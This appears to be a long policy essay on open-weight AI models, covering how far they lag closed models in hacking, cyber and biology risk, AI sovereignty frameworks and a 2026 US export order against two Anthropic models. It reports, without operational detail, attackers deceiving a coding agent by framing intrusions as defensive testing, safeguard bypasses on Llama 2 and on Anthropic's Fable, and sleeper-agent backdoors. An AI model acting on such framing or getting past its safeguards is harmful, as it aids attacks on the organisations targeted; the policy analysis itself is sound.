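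Kimi K3 added a moderate amount of risk compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. The difference was eight percentage points on one test and six steps on the other. Kimi K3 added no capability that closed models lacked, but it made a weaker version of their capability available without supervision. NTIA's conditions require both comparisons, and a developer that reports only one can make its release look safer than it is.

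### How far behind open models are

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open model reaching it. For hacking, the main estimates come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, as does the AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka. His figures are in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate based on how long a task models can complete. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness.)

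| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | An index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | The length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
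| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | A different index of general ability | 93 days |

These numbers differ partly because models do not improve evenly across tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated network it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it was bad at sticking to a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

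The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the choice of dates. Raschka looks for the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November, the matching closed model was 64 days old. By 3 December it was 93 days old and no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days although neither model had changed. Barry's estimate seems to count back from the date of writing too, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise it as matching the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". AISI counts from the open model's release, which gives a shorter lag.

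The tests also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark is a product of its time. For example, if nearly every new model passes an old test, the test will show almost no gap between them.

AISI probably overestimated the lag in hacking a little, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, as a serious attacker would. But Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, open models are further behind the companies' best models than they seem, but outside defenders can't use those private models to prepare.

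It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for open models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the July figure was an improvement for open models. But Epoch AI's average of four months is slightly longer than its earlier estimate of three. Raschka's release-day figures go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

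How far open models lag behind closed ones probably matters less for safety than what open models can now do. In spring 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July AISI did not know whether open models would make similar jumps. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. It was the first open model to reach that level, although neither model could complete the hardest network. AISI thinks the lag has stayed broadly the same, but open models a few months behind the frontier are now much better at hacking than they were a year ago.

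Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Yet *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. The reduction may have made some difference, but outsiders can't tell how much without a comparison with the original version.

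### What a few months are worth

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time before people can download a model with the same ability. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders. NTIA called it the "policymaking runway" because a restriction on open weights works best before any open model has the ability.

A lag of four to seven months leaves little time to make a rule. SB 1047 spent about that long in the California legislature before the governor vetoed it. A government that starts drafting a law only after a closed model shows some new danger will probably finish after open models have caught up. The government needs to set the threshold and choose the response beforehand, as NTIA proposed, and then use tests of closed models to estimate when an open model will cross it.

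In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep the AI abilities behind such attacks from malicious users. If that is right, restricting closed models can only delay malicious users' access. The delay is long enough to fix a lot of software, but its benefit depends on how well defenders use it.

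They can use the preparation time properly only if they have access to the better closed model, and the June order against Anthropic showed how suddenly they can lose that access. A country that depends on another country's closed models may therefore have less time to prepare than the estimates suggest.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

The signatories of Microsoft's letter of 24 July think openness helps the people protecting computers more than the people attacking them. They include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, as well as the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since such models can be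 breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Amodei accepts much of the letter but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants tests before release to settle the question. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while many of the signatories publish open models or sell the chips and services used to run them.

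Good evidence shows that openness helps some defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to investigate the attack on its systems. NTIA had noted in 2024 that defenders can adapt open models to their own systems and use them to imitate attackers. It also cautioned that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house, so open models may add less to defence than their popularity suggests.

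In the June shutdown, customers lost access to the models. This supports the point about single points of failure, but it doesn't show that closed models are easier to misuse.

A campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is better evidence on misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state deceived the company's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The campaign supports the signatories' point that closed models can be misused, but Anthropic could detect it because the group was using its service and not a downloaded model.

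*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that open models can help attackers. When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the correction, work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. In a controlled test, the open model GLM-5.3 used this method to write exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Even defenders who have months to prepare for a new model may have only a short time to protect users once a fix is public. Faster updates would help whatever happens to open models.

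Low prices also make open models more useful to attackers than their lag in capability suggests. AISI estimated that an attempt on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Defenders save money too, but fixing the same machine many times doesn't make up for missing one flaw.

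Openness also makes it easier to study how models fail, which can help attackers as well as defenders. Researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop defences, as the signatories say. But NTIA cites a trick discovered on Meta's Llama 2 that also got around the safeguards of the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Findings from open models can therefore make closed ones less safe, at least until their developers fix the problem.

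The effects of powerful open models have so far been less dramatic than many people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, recalls the warnings that followed the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. One podcaster had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert thought that the open model GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos, but more than a month after its release he could find little public evidence that much had changed. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in cybercrime without transforming it.

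By the end of October, researchers had disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacks had increased. He still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. The disclosures don't show whether open models help attackers or defenders more, because people can fix a flaw once it is disclosed. Successful attacks may also take months to become known, so the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that one won't happen.

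Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems. They think AI increases the number of such attacks but does not yet break into well-maintained systems. This is fairly encouraging for large companies with good security teams. Small organisations that rarely update their software are more at risk, and AISI and CAISI thought Kimi K3 could attack networks like theirs.

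Open models seem to help both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and who gains more depends on how quickly defenders fix the vulnerabilities the models find. Both the signatories' confidence that defenders will win and the predictions of immediate disaster look premature.

### Attack and defence in biology

The signatories' argument about defence covers cyberattacks but not biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have the greatest advantage. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a government has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. A four-month lag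 therefore helps defenders secure software but does almost nothing to help them prepare for an unknown virus.

This is an argument about what could happen, and Amodei doesn't offer test results to support it. The main doubt is whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people from building weapons. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that making a weapon, which takes laboratory equipment and practical skill, may be harder than designing one. If production remains the main obstacle, a model that answers questions well adds little danger, but one that can guide a beginner through laboratory work and explain what went wrong could add a great deal. NTIA's chapter also mentions the concern that models might become better laboratory assistants.

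NTIA's finding that models gave no more help than the internet is more than two years old, and there is much less recent public testing in biology than in cybersecurity. Besides OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, there are results on GLM-5.2 from SaferAI, a safety non-profit, cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. These results make it hard to argue that open models are too weak in biology to matter, though a model that does well on test questions may not be able to help somebody produce a pathogen. AISI also warns that its estimates of the lag in hacking don't cover other fields.

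If a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model, other people may be able to add it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made this point in comments to NTIA about Evo, a specialised open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and researchers use them in gene therapy, so the example is not alarming in itself.

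In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered language models resisted extensive retraining on the missing biology, which gives some reason to hope that developers can make such knowledge difficult to restore. Biology may therefore be both the field where a dangerous release would do the most harm and the one where developers can do the most to prevent it. But they would have to decide what to filter without good evidence of how dangerous the unfiltered model would be.

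## What does it mean for a country to steer AI?

A government can't decide which of these risks to accept unless it has some influence over the AI its people use. Officials and researchers usually call that influence AI sovereignty, but the term has three different meanings. It can mean making everything at home, from chips to chatbots. It can mean having the legal power to forbid a model or attach conditions to its use. Or it can mean being able to choose among models and suppliers, and to change that choice if it turns out badly.

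A country can have one of these without the others. A state with strict laws and no engineers can ban a foreign model but can't assess whether a ban is justified. A small country with good engineers and several suppliers may be able to drop a bad model within weeks, even if it makes no chips.

*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces the confusion partly to older arguments about internet and data sovereignty, which never produced a stable definition. The vagueness helped politicians win support for broad programmes and let authoritarian governments present censorship as sovereignty. Even "compute sovereignty" is ambiguous. It might mean that the data centres are on a country's territory, that domestic firms own them, or that domestic firms supply the chips. An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt that runs on American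 chips meets only the territorial definition.

### Self-sufficiency and the power to forbid

Almost no country can produce everything it needs for AI. The Tony Blair Institute puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15% in China, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) divides AI into layers, from minerals and energy up to applications. It ranks the United States as a leader in every layer except physical inputs, yet the country imports nearly all its critical minerals and relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. It ranks China as a leader in every layer, but in chip manufacturing only for older generations of chips. If neither country is self-sufficient, self-sufficiency is unrealistic for nearly every other country.

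Partial self-sufficiency can still make sense. The Tony Blair Institute opposes full self-sufficiency, but wants countries to keep enough domestic computing to keep health care and national security running through an interruption.

Legal power is much easier to acquire, and every government has some. A government can order a foreign company to stop serving its residents, but it has little means of making one continue, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026. It will also hesitate to ban a model that its hospitals or tax offices can't do without. The power to forbid is therefore much more useful to a country that has alternatives, which is the main argument for thinking of sovereignty as a capacity.

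### Belli's framework

*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) gives the most developed account of this view. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity "to understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, so that it keeps agency and control over them. He rejects self-sufficiency as a goal, even though his definition includes the word "develop". In his view, a state must still be able to make important choices: to switch providers, impose conditions, adapt the technology and take part in making international rules.

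Belli says this capacity depends on three things. Agency is the ability to make such choices while depending on others. It requires people who understand the systems, access on fair terms and the means to adapt AI to local languages and needs. Interoperability means that products from different suppliers work together and that users can move their data between them. Without it, a ministry that leaves a supplier may have to rebuild everything. Common standards are of little use without other suppliers to buy from, so Belli also wants industrial policy to help create them.

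Openness lowers the cost of entry and lets more people experiment, but Belli is wary of treating it as good in itself. Large companies build open components into proprietary products and keep most of the value. A state without people who can modify or audit open technology also risks "passive dependency".

Belli applies the pillars to eight layers of AI:

| Layer | What a country needs |
| --- | --- |
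| Data | Good local datasets, shared standards and institutions that manage data in the public interest |
| Software and models | The ability to develop, fine-tune and run models |
| Computing hardware | A strong position somewhere in the supply chain, though not full production |
| Connectivity | Reliable, affordable internet access that doesn't favour certain services |
| Energy and minerals | Secure access to the resources that data centres use |
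| People | Digital literacy, education and research |
| Cybersecurity | Protection of infrastructure and supply chains from interference |
| AI safety frameworks | Standards that keep models robust, predictable and in line with domestic rules |

The list identifies eight things for a government to consider, but not which ones to give up if it can't afford them all. Belli advises concentrating money on a few areas where a country can build a lasting advantage.

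Belli also suggests asking whether a policy that claims to promote sovereignty increases the country's ability to make independent choices, reduces lock-in (the cost and difficulty of leaving a supplier), and preserves openness without creating new vulnerabilities. These questions are meant to expose "sovereignty-washing", such as a local cloud service that depends on a foreign provider or a "national" AI system built on a foreign-controlled model. The Tony Blair Institute similarly describes technology companies selling "sovereignty as a service", meaning local data centres and compliance packages that look like independence but deepen the customer's dependence.

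### Managed interdependence

In a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, which they call "managed interdependence". They add that a government should map what it depends on in each layer and identify which dependencies it can realistically reduce. It should then find more suppliers and partners, and write interoperability and portability into its standards and contracts. They also warn that sovereignty can become a cover for protectionism. To tell the two apart, they suggest asking whether a policy builds domestic capacity while leaving room for competition, or simply discriminates against foreign firms.

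The Tony Blair Institute sorts a government's options in each layer into "Control, Steer, Depend". Controlling a system means owning it, operating it exclusively or having direct legal authority over it, while steering means influencing it through regulation, purchasing, partnerships and standards. This meaning of steering is narrower than the ability to change course, which a country needs even in the layers it controls. The institute concedes that steering can become symbolic if a state cannot enforce rules or shape demand.

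It also distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A "maker" develops systems jointly with foreign partners or negotiates a transfer of technology. A "taker" adopts systems whole and has little ability to modify, audit or govern them. Two countries that buy the same model could therefore differ greatly in how much they can modify, audit or govern it.

### A planner's model of sovereignty and openness

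Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, try to turn the balance between independence and openness into a calculation. The two researchers, who work at the consulting company Accenture, imagine a planner dividing a public budget among data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and norms (N), which means fitting AI to local languages and values. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sovereignty index S is their weighted average:

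S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights w add up to 1 and express how much the planner cares about each item. Spending raises a score quickly at first and then more slowly. For data, the formula is

D = 1 − e^(−a_D·x_D),

where x_D is the amount spent on data and a_D is how effectively the country turns money into capacity. Computing and norms follow the same formula. Models get a bonus, because building them takes both data and computing:

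M = 1 − e^(−a_M·x_M) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1.

Here θ is the strength of the bonus.

Suppose a country spends one unit of money each on data, computing, models and norms, with every a equal to 1, θ equal to 0.5 and equal weights. Data, computing and norms then score 0.63 each, models score 0.83, and S is 0.68. If the country moves its computing money to models, the computing score falls to zero and the bonus disappears. S drops to 0.53, although the score for models rises slightly, to 0.86. A planner who cared only about models would call this an improvement, even though the drop in S makes it look like a mistake.

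The planner also chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (fully networked), to make overall welfare W as large as possible:

W = α·S + (1 − α)·g·ln(1 + k·O) − λ·p·O

The weight α is how much the planner values sovereignty compared with the benefits of openness. The size of those benefits depends on g, and k determines how soon they start to level off. Each unit of openness adds exposure p, and λ is the planner's sensitivity to that risk. The best level of openness is

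O* = (1 − α)·g/(λ·p) − 1/k,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

When g = 1, k = 4, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, a planner with α = 0.3 should choose complete openness, and one with α = 0.5 should choose openness of 0.75. At α = 0.7 the planner should choose 0.35, and at α = 0.9 the planner should choose isolation. The technology and the dangers are the same in all four cases, so the choices differ only because the planners' preferences do.

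Singh and Sengupta conclude that isolation and complete openness are rarely the best options. Their formula doesn't establish this, because it gives an answer between the two only if (1 − α)·g/(λ·p) falls between 1/k and 1 + 1/k, and they don't estimate these quantities for any country. When they apply the model to India, they assume α is about 0.7 and take the cost of public money from estimates published in 1987.

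Some of Singh and Sengupta's advice depends less on the exact weights. A planner should fund each item until the next rupee would do more good elsewhere, but that is true of most budgets. Data and computing make each other more valuable whenever θ is above zero and the planner cares at all about models. This is plausible, but Singh and Sengupta assume it without measuring it.

A more serious limitation is that O does not appear in the formula for S, so in the model, using foreign technology neither builds nor erodes a country's capacity. O also combines open models, foreign cloud services and joint research. Downloading an AI model's weights therefore counts as the same kind of openness as renting a closed model, even though a provider can suddenly cut off access only to the rented one. The model is useful for making a government state how much it values independence, but it doesn't show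 whether open models would make a country more independent.

### Is the capacity view too forgiving?

If sovereignty means having choices within limits, it is hard to say when a country has lost it. Nearly any purchase gives a government some new option, so it can easily answer yes to Belli's question about independent choices. A minister who signs a ten-year contract with one foreign supplier can call it managed interdependence. Self-sufficiency is at least easy to check, by looking at whether a country makes its own chips.

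The capacity view can also be used to excuse dependence. Stanford HAI contrasts "harder" sovereignty, meaning self-sufficiency, with a "softer" kind in which governments keep some strategic control over what they depend on. It warns that the softer kind may create a false sense of security, because suppliers keep their leverage. For instance, the Tony Blair Institute recommends long-term agreements with AI companies that guarantee computing capacity and forbid interruptions. Such a contract should help if the supplier finds a better customer, but probably not if the supplier's own government orders it to cut off service.

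A country can try to acquire leverage, such as scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable data or a market too large for suppliers to lose. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days after the June order, cautions that such leverage may work only once. After a country uses it, or even threatens to, companies will look for other sources and customers.

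Some of the advice also comes from organisations with ties to the suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to both institutions behind the report by Tanner and colleagues, who state that donations did not influence it. The Tony Blair Institute thanks staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for their advice. These ties hardly affect the case against self-sufficiency, which rests on checkable facts about supply chains. They matter more for advice on how much dependence is acceptable, because that is a matter of judgement.

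Stanford HAI nevertheless sides with the softer view, defining sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and, if necessary, rearrange them. This is vague, but I think we can fix that with a more specific test that a country could clearly fail. We can ask whether a particular institution could replace or stop a particular system within a set time and at a cost it could bear.

### Signs that a country can change course

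*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) develops this narrower question in a review of 72 sources and proposes five conditions: institutions must recognise and keep relevant knowledge, pass it on to one another, protect people who raise serious objections, give somebody the authority to correct mistakes and preserve a workable alternative.

To steer AI, a country needs both authority over its use and workable alternatives. Suppose an oversight committee can order a hospital to stop using an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to work without it. Suppose a second hospital could easily switch to a different system, but nobody is obliged to consider evidence that the present one is failing. Neither hospital can really change course. A government that can ban a model but not replace it is in the same position as the first hospital.

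Tran regards a list of other suppliers, or a contractual right to leave, as weak evidence that an institution could switch. A tested move, a funded plan for keeping the service running and staff who still have the necessary skills are better evidence. The same distinction can be extended to auditing, adapting and refusing a model:

| Ability | Weak sign | Stronger sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch supplier | A list of alternatives or a right to end the contract | A trial move to another system that kept the service running |
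| Audit a model | A legal right to inspect it | Independent tests, and an authority that has to respond to the results |
| Adapt a model | A licence that permits changes | Local staff who changed the model and still maintain it without outside help |
| Refuse a model | A law that allows a ban | A documented refusal or suspension, with a fallback that works |

Even the stronger signs need interpretation. A ministry may change supplier because of a price rise or a budget cut, without learning anything about the system. It may also keep a system for good reasons after properly examining the evidence against it. A domestic supplier is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one. Spare staff, trial moves and fallbacks cost money, so a government has to decide which services justify them.

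Nobody can yet rank countries by these abilities. Tran examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for the United States, China and France, and found that they contain little information about correction or exit. On the IMF's index of preparedness for AI in 2023, the United States scored about 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64, but the index doesn't measure whether a French hospital, for example, could leave its supplier. A single national score might be misleading anyway, since a country can be good at buying medical software and still depend completely on foreign computing.

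Tran's conditions are a proposal, and no study has tested whether a country needs all five. But they help distinguish countries that can steer AI from those that have only announced plans to. According to the Stanford FSI memo, many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

### Why safety testing is part of steering

Switching, adapting and refusing all depend on knowing what a model does. A ministry that wants to replace a model has to find out whether the new one is safe enough. If it can't run or understand tests, it has to trust the seller. The Tony Blair Institute warns of "sleeper agents", which behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour, and of models that are more likely to suggest insecure code to users in rival countries. A developer might not know about such a flaw, or might have reasons not to disclose it.

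So it makes sense that Belli includes safety frameworks among the eight layers. Belli argues that rigorous standards let a state adopt open systems with confidence. Safety rules can conflict with sovereignty when a common standard limits what a government may decide, but the ability to test models supports both.

Few countries have that ability. Tanner and colleagues report that a small number of firms and countries hold most of the capacity to train and evaluate leading models, and that independent access to safety testing is limited. They advise countries that can't afford to train such models to build evaluation capacity anyway. Britain, for example, depends on foreign chips, cloud companies and frontier models, but it has its own testing institute. The institute could examine Kimi K3 before the weights were public, so British ministers didn't have to rely only on Moonshot's description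 of the model.

Testing a model once, at purchase, is not enough. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, further training and links to outside services can gradually change how a model behaves and bring back foreign dependence. A small country could save money by relying on another government's tests, but it would still need people who can judge whether those tests cover its languages and uses.

A government that can test AI models may still not test for the gravest dangers. The Stanford FSI memo reports that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mostly about dependence and market concentration. Cyberattacks, biological threats and AI agents that escape control have not been central, because they often seem remote. Even when Washington blocked access to Anthropic's model, people abroad were mainly alarmed by the "kill switch", not by what the model could do.

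Without a common safety standard, many governments would probably test whether a model works well in their language before testing whether it could help someone start a pandemic. Such a standard would work only if governments were persuaded to look for harms that might fall mainly on other countries. The memo suggests that their priorities could change if powerful models spread and cause serious damage across borders, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Governments that waited until then to train testers would be starting late.

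## Do open models give a country that capacity?

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how suddenly a country can lose access to a closed model. A downloaded model on the country's own machines would have kept running, but steering AI also requires things that open weights don't supply.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable had the stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while only a small group of partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, a letter from the US Commerce Department required a licence to send either model outside the United States or provide it to any foreign person inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable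 way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users' access to both models but kept its older ones available.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from foreigners.

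Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. In mid-June the letter was still secret, and Tech Policy Press noted that a security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Mayer Brown, one of the two legal grounds was a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order applied to every foreign person, including citizens of America's allies. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

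Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually had no remedy under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that buying through a large cloud platform did not help, because Anthropic had to comply and its models disappeared from the platforms too. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained that the order, which was meant to stop cyberattacks, had hurt the people who defend against them.

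The US government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Meanwhile, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

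This was a fairly mild test of dependence. Few customers can have relied heavily on a three-day-old model, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older ones. An order that covered all of a company's models, or lasted a year, would do far more damage. But the episode showed that allies may get no notice and that American organisations may get their access back first.

### What a downloaded model protects against

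The idea that downloaded weights protect a country from its suppliers is older than the June order. Three months earlier, Grogan (2026) wrote in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with the weights "commands the capability on its own terms".

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, make a more cautious case. They don't want countries to give up closed models. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. For critical work, an organisation should store the weights locally, own enough computing power to run them and regularly practise switching over. It would then still have AI if a supplier cut it off, though the AI would be worse.

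They set out what a country without a frontier developer can realistically buy, with rough costs:

| Form of sovereignty | What the country gets | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference (running models) | Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier or government withdraws a model |
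| Data and governance | Control over the data that AI systems use, and legal power to audit them | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for local languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country can't judge or use what it has |

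Training a leading model costs far more than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. A government with many users would need several times that number, but it could still afford to run a model it could not have trained.

Hosting an open model protects a country only if the host is domestic. The largest open models are hard to run, so most customers will use them through specialised cloud companies. If the cloud company is American, a ministry again depends on a firm that the US government can instruct, although the ministry can move the same weights to another host. Almost every country also relies on foreign chips. A country that loses access to new chips can keep using those it has, but it can't add more or easily replace them.

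A fallback's usefulness also depends on the job. Sorting security logs, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing code don't require the best model available. But if attackers have a better model, Woodward and Rogoyski regard an older one as "a floor, not parity".

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think that access to frontier models remains a diplomatic problem even for well-prepared countries. Britain has a testing institute, a growing supply of public computing and a group of firms building an open-weight national model, yet British users lost access to Fable like everyone else. They want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

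Their own historical example suggests that such promises may not be enough. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Downloading a model is a much cheaper safeguard than launching satellites, but unlike Galileo, it leaves a country dependent on others to build the next model.

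### Whose models countries build on

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published a Sovereign AI Index in April 2026. It covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. About 70% of them involve at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Woodward and Rogoyski report CNAS's conclusion that a country which builds data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves its dependence to another layer of American technology, such as chips.

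Fifty of the projects are language models. Chavez (2026), who co-wrote the index, breaks them down further in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted existing open weights and four did both. So more than half of those 40 "national" models rest at least partly on a foreign company's work, or at least on work the government did not commission.

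Some of those 23 projects use more than one base model, which makes 36 uses in total. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech model Whisper for three. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile have built on Llama.

American companies therefore supplied nearly two-thirds of the base models. But the counts run only to January 2026, and use of Chinese models was already growing. Before 2025, only one project, in Singapore, had used the Chinese model Qwen. Four more did in 2025, one each quarter, with two in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the United Arab Emirates. Chavez estimates that if that pace held, about a quarter of new national models could be built on Chinese weights by the end of 2027.

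Most of these governments also publish the models they make. Of the 50 language models, 37 have open weights of some kind, and open weights have been promised for another six. Countries that start with someone else's open model therefore give others more open models to use, though so far these have mostly been models for particular languages, not replacements for the most capable ones.

### Swapping an American supplier for a Chinese one

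The best open models in 2026 are Chinese. *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) reports that on 14 July the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were all open models from Chinese firms. Its author, Mitchell Baker, co-founded Mozilla, and the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris published it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, was referring to China's dominance in open models when it warned of swapping one dependency for another.

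A dependency on Chinese open models would differ from the one that caused trouble in June. Nobody in China can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in Madrid, but Moonshot chose the model's training data and the behaviour it was trained to prefer, and it decides whether to publish a successor and under what licence. A ministry therefore has little say in how the model develops.

A further political risk is that the United States could restrict the use of open models abroad. A government can forbid its own companies to use an open model, and a powerful one can press its allies to do the same, so CEPA overstates the attraction of open-source AI when it says that "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use". Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if the United States began regulating which foreign open models its allies may use, a dependent country's American supplier and its Chinese fallback could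 both be subject to American decisions. They advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and not to assume that a download site will always offer them.

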